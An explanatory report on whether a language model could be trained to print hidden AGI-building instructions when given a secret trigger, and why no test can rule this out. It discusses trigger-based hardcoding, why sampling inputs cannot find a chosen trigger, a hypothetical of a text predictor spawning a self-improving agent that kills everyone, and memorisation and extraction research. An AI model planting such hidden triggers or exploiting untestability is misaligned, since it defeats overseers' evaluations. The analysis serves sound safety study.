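# Can a language model be hardcoded to output instructions for building an AGI, and why is that hard to rule out?

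## What the question asks, and why the answer is yes in principle

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and writes by choosing one piece after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. The question is whether a language model could contain instructions for building an AGI and output them, and whether anyone could establish that a given model does not.

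In this report, a *recipe* is text or code that a capable reader could follow to build an AGI. A model could output a recipe in two ways. It could reproduce text that was already in the model when given some input, which is a *hardcoded output*, or it could work out the text when asked, using general knowledge and reasoning, which is a *derived output*. No founding paper poses the question in these words. The question combines ideas from engineering, the philosophy of mind, and an argument among AI safety researchers about whether a machine that only writes can do harm.

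### From weights and a prompt to text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. A realistic vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. The model's parameters, or weights, are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model writes. The program splits a prompt into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and puts those lists through a long series of calculations that use the weights. These calculations produce one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. A sampling rule then picks a token, and the program appends it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text.

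The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. For a prompt c and a reply of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Such products shrink quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.9, it reproduces a 1,000-token passage (around 750 English words) word for word about once in 10^46 attempts. At 0.999 per token it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 0.9999 about 90 per cent. A model that picks its tokens at random from these probabilities must therefore be nearly certain at every step to recite reliably. If it always picks the most probable token, the correct one only has to rank first at each step. Training can produce near certainty because it adjusts the model's weights to make the token that came next in the training text more probable. If the same passage appears often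 enough, the probabilities of its tokens climb towards one.

### The existence argument

In most programming languages, a single line consisting of a print command and some text in quotation marks will put that text on the screen, whether it is a shopping list or a recipe. The program understands nothing, has no goals, and contains almost nothing apart from the text.

To hardcode a passage into a language model, a developer would choose a *trigger*, a particular input meant to produce an output that no ordinary input produces, and train the model repeatedly on the trigger followed by the passage. The procedure doesn't depend on what the passage means, so the arithmetic is the same for a recipe as for a page of the phone book. The passage does have to fit into what the weights can store, which researchers measure in bits per parameter. If it fits, some setting of the weights makes the model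 output it when given the trigger.

The last premise is that an AGI can run on a digital computer. If so, it is a file, a finite sequence of symbols, and a text that spells out the file and explains how to run it is a recipe for building an AGI. Nobody has proved that such a file exists, and someone who thinks that no computer program could be an AGI can reject the argument here. But the premise requires only that the text exists, not that anyone knows it.

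It follows that if a recipe exists and fits, some possible language model prints it. Neither simplicity nor a lack of goals would prevent a language model from producing something so dangerous, since a print command is simpler than a language model and has no goals. Showing that a particular model cannot print a recipe requires a different premise, such as one about the length of the text or where the model could have got it. However, this conclusion provides no way to find the right weights without already having the recipe, and it assigns no probability to any real model having them.

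### Block's lookup machine

Philosophers distinguished what a system says from how intelligent it is long before there were capable chatbots. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argued against a view derived from this test, that conversational intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

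Block's counterexample is a machine that only looks things up. People can type only finitely many different strings of sentences within an hour, because English has finitely many words. A large, clever and generously funded team goes through all these strings and records on tape the ones in which one party's contributions all make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

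Such a machine would converse as well as Bertha, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also emits sensible remarks that somebody else thought up. Unlike the person at the other end of a radio, however, the programmers finished their work before the interrogator asked anything.

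Block was writing about the concept of intelligence and made no claim about dangerous text, but his argument easily extends to it. If one of the strings on the tape began with a question about how to build an AGI and continued with a correct answer, the machine would type out that answer when asked the question. The same is true of a hardcoded recipe. We could learn from the output how much its author knew, but almost nothing about the machine.

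Block himself addressed the objection that his machine would be too large. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation uses 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. The Aunt Bertha machine is unbuildable because it must have an answer ready for anything anyone might say. A model with a hardcoded recipe avoids this combinatorial explosion because it needs only one stored text and one cue, and can otherwise be an ordinary working model.

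*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine would print the same words whichever account is right.

Real language models differ from Block's machine, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens to an operation that fetches entries from a stored table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) holds that research into the internal workings of models keeps finding more sophisticated mechanisms than a deflationary view allows. On that view, models come close to Block's machine because they rely on surface statistics or, at best, on a collection of shallow rules of thumb. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) surveys behavioural and mechanistic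 evidence and concludes, with some qualifications, that models do more than memorise and regurgitate. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a more guarded claim, that tests strongly suggest models do not *always* answer from a lookup table. This leaves open the possibility that a model reasons about most things and recites a few.

The same small model can give hardcoded answers at one stage of training and derived answers at another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The model first memorised answers, then acquired a general procedure for computing them, and then lost the memorised answers. A tester who tried only sums from the training set could have got correct answers both early and late in training, and couldn't have told from those answers whether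 the model had memorised or computed them.

### Three meanings of "can output"

Whether a model "can" output a recipe depends on how much work the word has to do.

On the weakest reading, "can" means that the probability is not zero. Softmax never returns an exact zero, so in theory every text has some probability after every prompt. This includes correct instructions for building an AGI and the same instructions with a fatal mistake in the middle. If a program picks uniformly from 100,000 tokens, it produces a given text of 1,000 tokens with probability (1/100,000)^1000, which is 10^-5000. Even that program "can" output the instructions in this sense, as can every language model. This sense of the word therefore doesn't help distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

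Models as people often run them cannot produce every text after every prompt, because common sampling rules discard unlikely tokens before choosing the next one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, such as the top 50. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 0.95. Tokens outside the group get a probability of exactly zero, so a text becomes impossible after a given prompt if even one of its tokens is discarded. This is a limited safeguard, because the same text may be possible after another prompt, and these rules do not block a stored text whose tokens all rank near the top.

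A more useful meaning is *reachability*: there is some input a person could actually supply that makes the model print a recipe with appreciable probability, for example one time in a hundred. The input should not count if it already contains the recipe, whether all at once or in pieces. A competent model may well repeat a recipe that a user pastes into the prompt, but this gives the user nothing new.

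Another claim, about *ordinary use*, is that recipes turn up noticeably often in response to what people really type. Whether this is true depends on the users as much as on the weights. Suppose a model outputs a recipe only when it is given a trigger of twenty arbitrary tokens. Someone typing tokens at random would hit the trigger with probability 10^-100 per attempt, so millions of people could use the model for years and see nothing odd, but someone who knew the trigger would get the recipe on the first try. Years of use without incident are therefore good evidence about ordinary use but very little evidence about reachability, which is what matters for the question of hardcoding.

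### Is a system that only writes text safe?

Even if a language model can output a recipe for building an AGI, the text builds nothing by itself. In a series of long online conversations that began in September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether that makes a text-only system safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, set up the discussion, and Nate Soares moderated it.

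Ngo distinguished understanding the world from pursuing goals in it. He suggested that a system trained mainly to make predictions would by default lack much of the mental machinery that people use to get what they want. He therefore thought it plausible that developers could build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic, meaning less disposed to act towards ends of their own. Yudkowsky replied that every AI output affects the world, whatever it is labelled. He also doubted that training would produce such understanding without agency, and compared the hope to building a system that drives red cars very well but has no basic ability to drive blue ones. He allowed that a theorem-proving machine might be superhuman without being agentic, but he saw no way for theorems alone to protect the world from later, more dangerous systems, which was the job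 he had in mind.

The exchange came closest to recipes when Ngo imagined a system that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked why that would be safer. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he saw no obvious difference between it sending the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and a person reading them and typing them into an email. Ngo then distinguished a planner that solves hypothetical problems from an agent that tries to achieve something in its actual situation. Yudkowsky granted that such a planner was a coherent idea and might be noticeably less dangerous, but said it would become dangerous, with no internal change, if someone gave it the real world as its next hypothetical problem. He said the danger came from "the structure of planning".

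Soares then voiced a thought he expected some listeners to have, that the planner only outputs descriptions of plans while the agent carries them out. Ngo called this a nice way of phrasing one of his points. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference is real, but added that a single line of code is enough to turn the planner into an agent.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates a similar idea with a story. Someone asks a text predictor with no desires or memory how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. It recommends buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a few lines of code that would query the model repeatedly and run whatever programs came back. In one version of the story, somebody runs the code, and it grows into a self-improving system that kills everyone. Although the predictor never aimed at anything, it produced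 an agent because an agent was a good answer to the question.

In what the essay calls its true ending, though, the user reads the code and doesn't run it, and the author admits that one could take this as a sign that systems without agency are much safer. Readers argue both sides in the comments. One objects that carrying out a plan takes thought at every stage, so it is misleading to separate a brilliant plan from a dumb executor. Another expects somebody to build a tool that runs such code at the press of a button. Coding agents that execute their own commands now do much the same, which makes the true ending less reassuring than it was when the essay appeared.

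*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation in which John Wentworth places the danger even further from the agent, in the plans themselves, before anyone has chosen or acted on one. He considers a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that would work, he argues, involve acquiring resources and power, and most ways of doing that are hostile to human values, because those values take far more information to specify than power-seeking does. The hard part is finding a good plan in the list, whoever or whatever searches it.

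A reply beneath the post, evidently from Ngo, applies the argument to tasks other than curing cancer. The argument fails for "win a chess game against a grandmaster", since chess programs do that without taking over anything, but it looks sound for "take over the galaxy". The argument has the same form in each case, so something other than its form must determine whether it holds for a given task. This seems right, and it applies to working out how to build an AGI as much as to curing cancer.

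How far this applies to a recipe for AGI depends on whether the model derives the recipe or has it hardcoded. Yudkowsky offered Ngo a program that very safely outputs a high-level plan for saving the world. It was an echo command, equivalent to print, with a line telling Ngo to go and do it. The program is safe because the plan is worthless. Yudkowsky said that what matters is how hard the agent has to work to come up with the plan. That is a sensible criterion for a derived recipe, since a model able to work out how to build an AGI would be formidable before it output anything. But it misses hardcoded recipes, because an echo command can print a working recipe without any planning if somebody else did the hard part earlier, like the programmers behind Aunt Bertha. Elsewhere in the conversation, Yudkowsky speaks of a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that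 actually work. A reader could build things from such a textbook even though it has no goals.

Ngo's side is still right on an important point: a printed recipe has no effect until a reader, human or machine, acts on it, and that reader needs skill, equipment and time. These requirements are a real barrier between the output and the harm, but they don't affect whether the output can occur.

### What ruling it out would take

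To show that a model can output a recipe, one input is enough. To show that it cannot, someone has to establish a claim about every input. Write X for the set of inputs that do not already contain a recipe, R for the set of texts that would serve as one, and ε for some very small number. The claim is then

for every c in X, the sum of P(r | c) over all r in R is less than ε

The bound cannot in general be zero, because softmax gives everything a little probability.

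R is hard to search for. Instructions can be paraphrased, translated or rewritten in another programming language and still work, so a search for one particular wording covers only a small part of R, and a tester who doesn't already have such instructions can't say what most of its members look like. X is finite because a model accepts only so many tokens at a time, much as Block's list of conversations is finite, so a tester could in principle try every input. But there are 10^100 sequences of just twenty tokens, and a machine that had run a billion billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 of them. The combinatorial explosion that makes Block's machine impractical is therefore a problem for someone searching for a hidden text, but not for the person who hides it.

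Testers can try a sample of inputs, but a sample supports statistical conclusions only about inputs like those in it, and whoever picks a trigger can choose one unlike any of them. A claim about every input must therefore rest on more than trying inputs, such as an argument about what the weights could store.

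## How long the instructions would have to be

A hardcoded recipe has to fit in a model's weights, so a model too small to store the shortest recipe cannot contain one. To rule out a recipe in a particular model this way, someone would have to know how long the shortest recipe is, and nobody has a working recipe to measure. Counting the bits in something that would serve as a recipe would still give an upper limit on that length, but a lower limit is much harder to find.

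### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object as its output. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes the complexity of a string x as

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The string "01" repeated a million times has very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. For a record of two million coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it. The programming language matters little for long strings, since switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two.

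A variant, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the computer is also given another text, y. For a recipe, y can stand for what the reader already knows, which affects how long the recipe has to be. An engineer who has trained language models needs far less text than one who has never seen a computer.

No program can compute K. Anyone can lower the estimate for x by finding a shorter program that prints it, but no general procedure can confirm that the latest find is the shortest, because a shorter program may still be running and might yet print x. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, but this doesn't identify which strings those are. So no general method can prove that every recipe is too long for a given model. If length is all that counts, the upper limits on the shortest recipe are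 very low.

### A general agent in one line

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent meant to do well in any environment that a computer could simulate. The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. This goes on until the last cycle, m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in a single line:

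aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each "max" and each Σ (sum) show what it ranges over. The line is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Its weight, 2^(−ℓ(q)), halves with every extra bit, so simple explanations count for more than complicated ones.
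- U runs q on the actions a₁ to aₘ. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce everything the agent has observed so far and would go on to produce a particular imagined future.
- The square brackets hold the total reward in that future.
- The alternating max and Σ look ahead much as a chess program does. On the agent's turns, max picks the best action; on the environment's turns, Σ averages over what might come back.
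- "arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum, and that is the action the agent takes.

AIXI starts with no knowledge of the world and learns by dropping every program that its experience contradicts. Hutter calls it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, in quotation marks, and argues that it could learn any learnable task. He has proved narrower claims, such as that no other agent can match or beat it in every environment.

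Nobody can run AIXI, because the last sum covers infinitely many programs. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell which. A computer could get closer to the right action by running more programs for longer, but there would be no way to confirm that it had found it. Hutter therefore describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

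Programmers have built cut-down versions of AIXI. The most powerful that Hutter reports, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. It uses a much narrower class of predictors instead of summing over all programs, and it samples possible futures instead of considering all of them. These changes make it possible to run, but its code is longer than AIXI's equation and it can handle fewer kinds of problem.

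### Short programs that take too long

Some short programs, unlike AIXI, would finish if given enough time, so a program doesn't have to be impossible to run to be short. But these programs are no more useful than AIXI.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, constructs a time-bounded version of AIXI named AIXItl. By his own ordering of agents, it is more intelligent than any other agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most time t per cycle. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes the basic method, which is to run every program within those limits and use the output of the one that gives the highest estimate of its own reward. Since a bad program could give any estimate, AIXItl first searches through proofs and admits only programs that provably do not overestimate their reward. Each cycle then takes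 time on the order of t × 2^l.

If an AGI program of l bits exists, along with a proof of this kind, then AIXItl with the right limits filled in would do at least as well by Hutter's measure, although its own text contains nothing about how the AGI works. That text would have to include some formal logic, a definition of a universal computer and a proof system, which would probably fit in a modest file. But AIXItl's running time grows in proportion to 2^l. The imaginary machine from the previous section, running a billion billion tests a second since the Big Bang, would by now have tested all programs of up to about 117 bits, the length of fewer than fifteen characters of ordinary text.

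Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973, has the same factor in its running time. Hutter introduces it with two algorithms that might solve a problem. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed until one finishes, which takes at most twice as long as the faster one would alone. Levin search does this with all programs at once. It gives each program p, of length ℓ(p), a share 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computer's time, checks each output, and stops at the first correct answer. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) states that if the best program has length ℓ and needs time t, including the check, the search takes at most 2^ℓ × t.

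"Run all programs this way until one passes the following test for AGI" is therefore a complete set of instructions, a few lines longer than the test itself. Nobody has a test that everyone would accept, and Levin search also needs one that is quick to apply. The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* avoids the need for a quick test by searching for proofs about programs. This replaces the large multiplying factor with a fixed delay, but *The New AI* warns that the delay may also be huge, and that either the factor or the delay may make universal search infeasible in practice.

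Levin himself doubts that the constants must be enormous. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), he argues that our brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet prove hard theorems, so they must contain some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. But he adds that every bit a programming language wastes doubles the search time, and admits it is "just a feeling" that human brains have a concise enough language.

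Even the most compact language still needs the bits that are not waste, so his argument doesn't make a blind search for an AGI feasible. People more likely succeed because they search in small steps and keep what they find. One search for 1,000 bits takes up to 2^1000 trials, while twenty searches for 50 bits each take up to 20 × 2^50 in total, which the imaginary machine would finish in a fraction of a second. Searching in steps works only if each piece can be recognized as useful before the rest is in place.

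### Counting time as well as length

Length alone, then, measures the wrong thing. Hutter's one line is shorter than any textbook on machine learning, but a reader who had only that line would be hardly any closer to an AGI. Levin's alternative, Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }

Adding one bit to a program is worthwhile if it at least halves the running time. Suppose one program for x is 1,000 bits long and takes 2^200 steps, for a score of 1,200, while another is 1,100 bits long and takes 2^60 steps, for a score of 1,160. The longer program is better because its score is lower. At a billion billion steps a second, it finishes in just over a second, while the shorter one needs more than a trillion trillion times the age of the universe. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because any program that runs for too long can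 be ruled out. Levin likewise notes that in mathematics, a shorter proof may be much harder to find than a longer one.

Blind search for x takes about 2^Kt(x) steps, while someone who already has the program only has to run it. Each non-redundant bit of a useful recipe halves the remaining search. Suppose a training program is 300 KB, or 2.4 million bits, and its training run needs 10^25 operations. The running time adds only 83 to the score. Whoever has the program still needs the chips and electricity for those 10^25 operations, but avoids a search that no computer could finish. This comparison overstates the recipe's value, since researchers don't search blindly. The recipe saves them however many years they would otherwise have spent finding the ideas.

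Charles Bennett's *logical depth* measures the computation needed to produce an object. The depth of x is the shortest time in which a program prints x, counting only programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one. The allowance s keeps an object from counting as deep merely because its shortest program happens to be slow. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly, and a million coin tosses are shallow because a long program can simply copy them out. A table of the best move in every chess position is apparently very deep, because the rules fit on a page but nobody knows a feasible way to compute the table from them.

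A trained model's weights are somewhat similar. If the training run is exactly repeatable, the weights can be fully described, given the training text, by the training code, its settings and the starting value for its random numbers. That description may be a millionth of the size of the weights, but computing the weights from it can take months.

### What existing systems suggest

The human genome offers one practical estimate. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes 2 bits, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 MB. People inherit their brains largely through the genome, and those brains can learn to do everything the definition of AGI requires. By this argument, the genome specifies a general learner in at most about 775 MB.

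Much of the genome appears to be unused, which only makes the bound looser. If a tenth of it mattered, the figure would fall to 78 MB. The more serious objection is that a genome isn't enough to make a capable adult. It works only inside a living cell, whose machinery the count leaves out, and development and learning add information for years. If a child took in just one kilobyte a second, twenty years of sixteen-hour days would add about 420 GB, more than 500 times the genome. Nobody knows how to translate the genome's chemical instructions into a learning program, and simulating the chemistry of a growing brain would raise the problem of time again.

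The figure for software is smaller. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, a small, complete system for building a chatbot. It has around 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python (Willison, *nanochat*, 2025). Running it for four hours on a rented machine with eight specialised chips costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a conversation. Twelve hours produces one slightly better than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The project's page, *nanochat*, lists every step from splitting text into tokens to serving the chatbot on a website. *Build a ChatGPT Clone for $100* (2025) puts the code at about 8,300 lines and 334 KB, or some 83,000 tokens.

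That count leaves out PyTorch, the large software library that nanochat relies on, as well as Python itself and gigabytes of training text. The resulting chatbot is also nowhere near an AGI. But nanochat shows that the code for making a chatbot can be far smaller than the chatbot itself. One version has 561 million parameters, which take up 1.1 GB at 16 bits each, more than 3,000 times the size of the code. Code for training on thousands of chips would be longer, but mostly because coordinating the chips is hard.

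John Carmack, the programmer who co-created the video game *Doom* and later turned to AGI, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2022 that the source code for AGI would likely be tens of thousands of lines rather than millions. He thought one person could conceivably write it. At nanochat's average of 40 bytes a line, that is 0.4 to 4 MB. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, each of which would probably fit on the back of an envelope. He offered no derivation and called his own claim "incredibly hubristic". His estimate also covers only the code, and he assumed the system would have large numbers of chips, plenty of data and a period of education once it could learn.

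| Object | Size | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code of nanochat | about 334 KB | Software libraries, training text, chips; the result is not an AGI |
| AGI source code, by Carmack's guess | about 0.4 to 4 MB | Data, chips, education; the insights themselves are unknown |
| Human genome | about 775 MB | The cell, development, learning |
| Weights of a model with a trillion parameters | 2 TB at 16 bits each | A short program to run them, chips; size alone doesn't make a model an AGI |

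### A recipe, a program or a trained model

These figures range over a factor of several million partly because they measure different kinds of instructions.

Instructions written in prose rely on the reader to fill in gaps. Carmack's insights, at a hundred words per envelope, would take up about 4 KB and would be very useful, but almost only to a team that could write the rest. Prose instructions also remain usable despite small errors, because a competent reader notices a misspelt word or a missing step.

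A training program leaves no such gaps in the procedure, so its user needs less understanding. But it tolerates errors less well, since one wrong character can stop it, and a subtler mistake can let it run for weeks and produce a poor model. The program also needs data and chips, and their cost to the user is a separate question from the program's length.

Finished weights leave nothing to build and need only a short program and enough hardware to run, but a person can't check them by reading. They would also be a very strange answer to a question. Written in hexadecimal, which uses two characters per byte, 2 TB of weights is four trillion characters. A chatbot producing 400 characters a second would take more than 300 years to output them, compared with about 14 minutes for nanochat's code.

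A hardcoded recipe would therefore probably be prose or code, between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes long. This range assumes that few ideas are missing and that the reader can get the training data elsewhere. If an AGI needed data that nobody has published, the instructions would have to include the data or a way of generating it, and could grow to gigabytes. Whether the instructions fit in a given model depends on how many bits each parameter can store.

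## How much text a model can store and repeat

A parameter stored as a 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, so a billion parameters can hold at most 16 billion bits. Training fills only part of that capacity. Researchers measure how much by training models on unpredictable data and then calculating how much of it the weights contain.

### Measuring capacity with random data

A model that correctly finishes a sentence from a novel may have stored the sentence, or it may have predicted the ending from general patterns in English. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model that reproduces it must have stored it.

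Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, generated sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token then carries 11 bits, since 2^11 = 2,048, and a sequence carries 704. A compression method called arithmetic coding can use a model's probabilities to encode a sequence x in −log₂ P(x) bits. The number of bits the model has memorised about x is the saving:

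m(x) = 704 − (−log₂ P(x))

An untrained model that gives every token a probability of 1/2,048 needs the full 704 bits to encode a 64-token sequence, so it saves nothing. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one half needs only 64 bits, so it has memorised 640 bits of the sequence. Adding up the savings over all the training sequences gives the total amount memorised.

The models in this experiment were small transformers, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. As Morris and colleagues gave a model more sequences, the total it stored rose and then levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits each. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers doubled the size of the weights but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

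An earlier measurement gave a lower figure. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They wrote these facts up as short biographies and calculated how many bits a model must hold to recall them as accurately as it did. The result was about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not lower the 2-bit figure, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. They counted facts that a model can use to answer differently worded questions, whereas a hardcoded recipe would be repeated word for word, which makes it closer to the random sequences.

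### Why the 2026 figures differ

Measurements of storage capacity published in 2026 range from 0.5 to almost 4 bits per parameter. Much of the spread comes from differences in how long the researchers trained their models and what they counted.

Training time alone makes a large difference. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-token test on a model with 2.2 million parameters. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when it was still improving slightly.

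The figure of 0.785 in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) comes from models with only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, which had to learn a single random label for each example. The training settings also worked against memorisation. One continually pulled the weights towards zero, another randomly blanked out a fifth of some internal values, and training stopped when progress stalled. Song and Ye wanted a figure to compare with other experiments that used the same settings, and they describe it as storage achieved, not as an upper limit.

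Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimated 0.5 to 1 bit. They trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, showing some far more often than others. They counted a sequence as memorised only if the model predicted at least 90 per cent of its bits correctly, so the estimate left out sequences that the model had mostly learned but that fell short of 90 per cent. The models were also still improving when training ended.

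*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. This claim depends on which parameters are counted. The largest dataset had 49,920 random facts, or about 700,000 bits, and the 4,617 parameters reported as enough to memorise it exclude the embedding table, which holds one of these lists per token and made up 99 per cent of the model. Counting only those 4,617 parameters would give about 150 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold. With the table included, the six largest datasets give between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found.

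Basareh and colleagues also found that memorising a given dataset required a much larger model when they tuned only two training settings, as they say earlier work had done, than when they tuned more.

Each of these figures is the capacity that some training procedure achieved, not an upper limit. Morris and colleagues call theirs a lower bound because training is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights. A proof that a recipe could not fit in a model would have to use the number of bits in the weights themselves, usually 16 per parameter. Even at 0.5 bits per parameter, though, a recipe would probably fit in most models.

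### What the theorems prove

Mathematical results on memorisation seem to allow far more storage than the experiments found. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proved that about √N parameters are both sufficient and necessary for a transformer to assign any chosen labels to N input sequences. Hardcoding a text is a task of this kind, because each input is the trigger followed by the text so far, and its label is the next token. By this rule, a text of a million tokens would need about a thousand parameters.

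Those parameters have to be very precise. There are 2^N ways to answer yes or no to N inputs, so a model that can be set to give any of them needs at least 2^N different settings, which takes at least N bits. A thousand parameters can hold a million bits only if each has about a thousand binary digits. Kajitsuka and Sato account for this precision, and note that some earlier theorems assume infinitely precise parameters. If each parameter has 16 bits, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the amount of random data stored, as most of the experiments found.

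The proof also assumes that the inputs are well separated, meaning that the lists of numbers for two different tokens are never too similar. Sontag proved in 1997 that without this assumption, a model needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

### Which instructions fit

The table converts the previous section's length estimates into numbers of parameters. It uses the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues and, as a pessimistic alternative, the lowest estimate from Nguyen and colleagues.

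| Text to store | Bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Parameters at 0.5 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of nanochat, 334 KB | 2.7 million | 740,000 | 5.3 million |
| A recipe of 1 MB | 8 million | 2.2 million | 16 million |
| Carmack's highest guess, 4 MB | 32 million | 8.9 million | 64 million |
| Human genome, 775 MB | 6.2 billion | 1.7 billion | 12.4 billion |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model, 2 TB | 16 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 32 trillion |

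In 2019, the largest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, enough to store a 1 MB recipe many times over. The same recipe would take up about two millionths of a trillion-parameter model's capacity. These figures overstate the space needed because they treat the recipe as random, while a model that already predicts English and Python well needs to store only what it would otherwise get wrong.

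A model with a trillion parameters cannot store the weights of another finished model of the same size. At 16 bits per parameter, those weights take up 16 trillion bits, and the model can memorise only about 3.6 trillion. It could store the weights of a model with at most about 225 billion parameters, and only if it stored nothing else.

Compression weakens this conclusion somewhat. Morris and colleagues mention that other researchers have compressed models to below 2 bits per parameter while keeping much of their usefulness. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take up 2 trillion bits, which would in theory fit in a host of the same size but use more than half of its capacity. Printing it in hexadecimal at 400 characters a second would take about 40 years. Size therefore makes it impractical to hardcode a finished model as large as its host, but it does not rule out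 hardcoding instructions for building one.

This arithmetic extends measurements on small models to very large ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers some indirect support for doing so. Li asked 93 models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, up to 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network on each token, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token. The test measured correct answers rather than bits stored, but nothing in the results suggests that storage stops growing at large sizes.

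### Reciting whole books

A model may have enough capacity to store a text but never output it. Much of the evidence about models reciting long texts comes from research prompted by copyright lawsuits over books.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that developers had used to train several models. The researchers started a new passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They used the first 50 tokens of each passage as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average probability of about 87 per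 cent for each of the 50 tokens.

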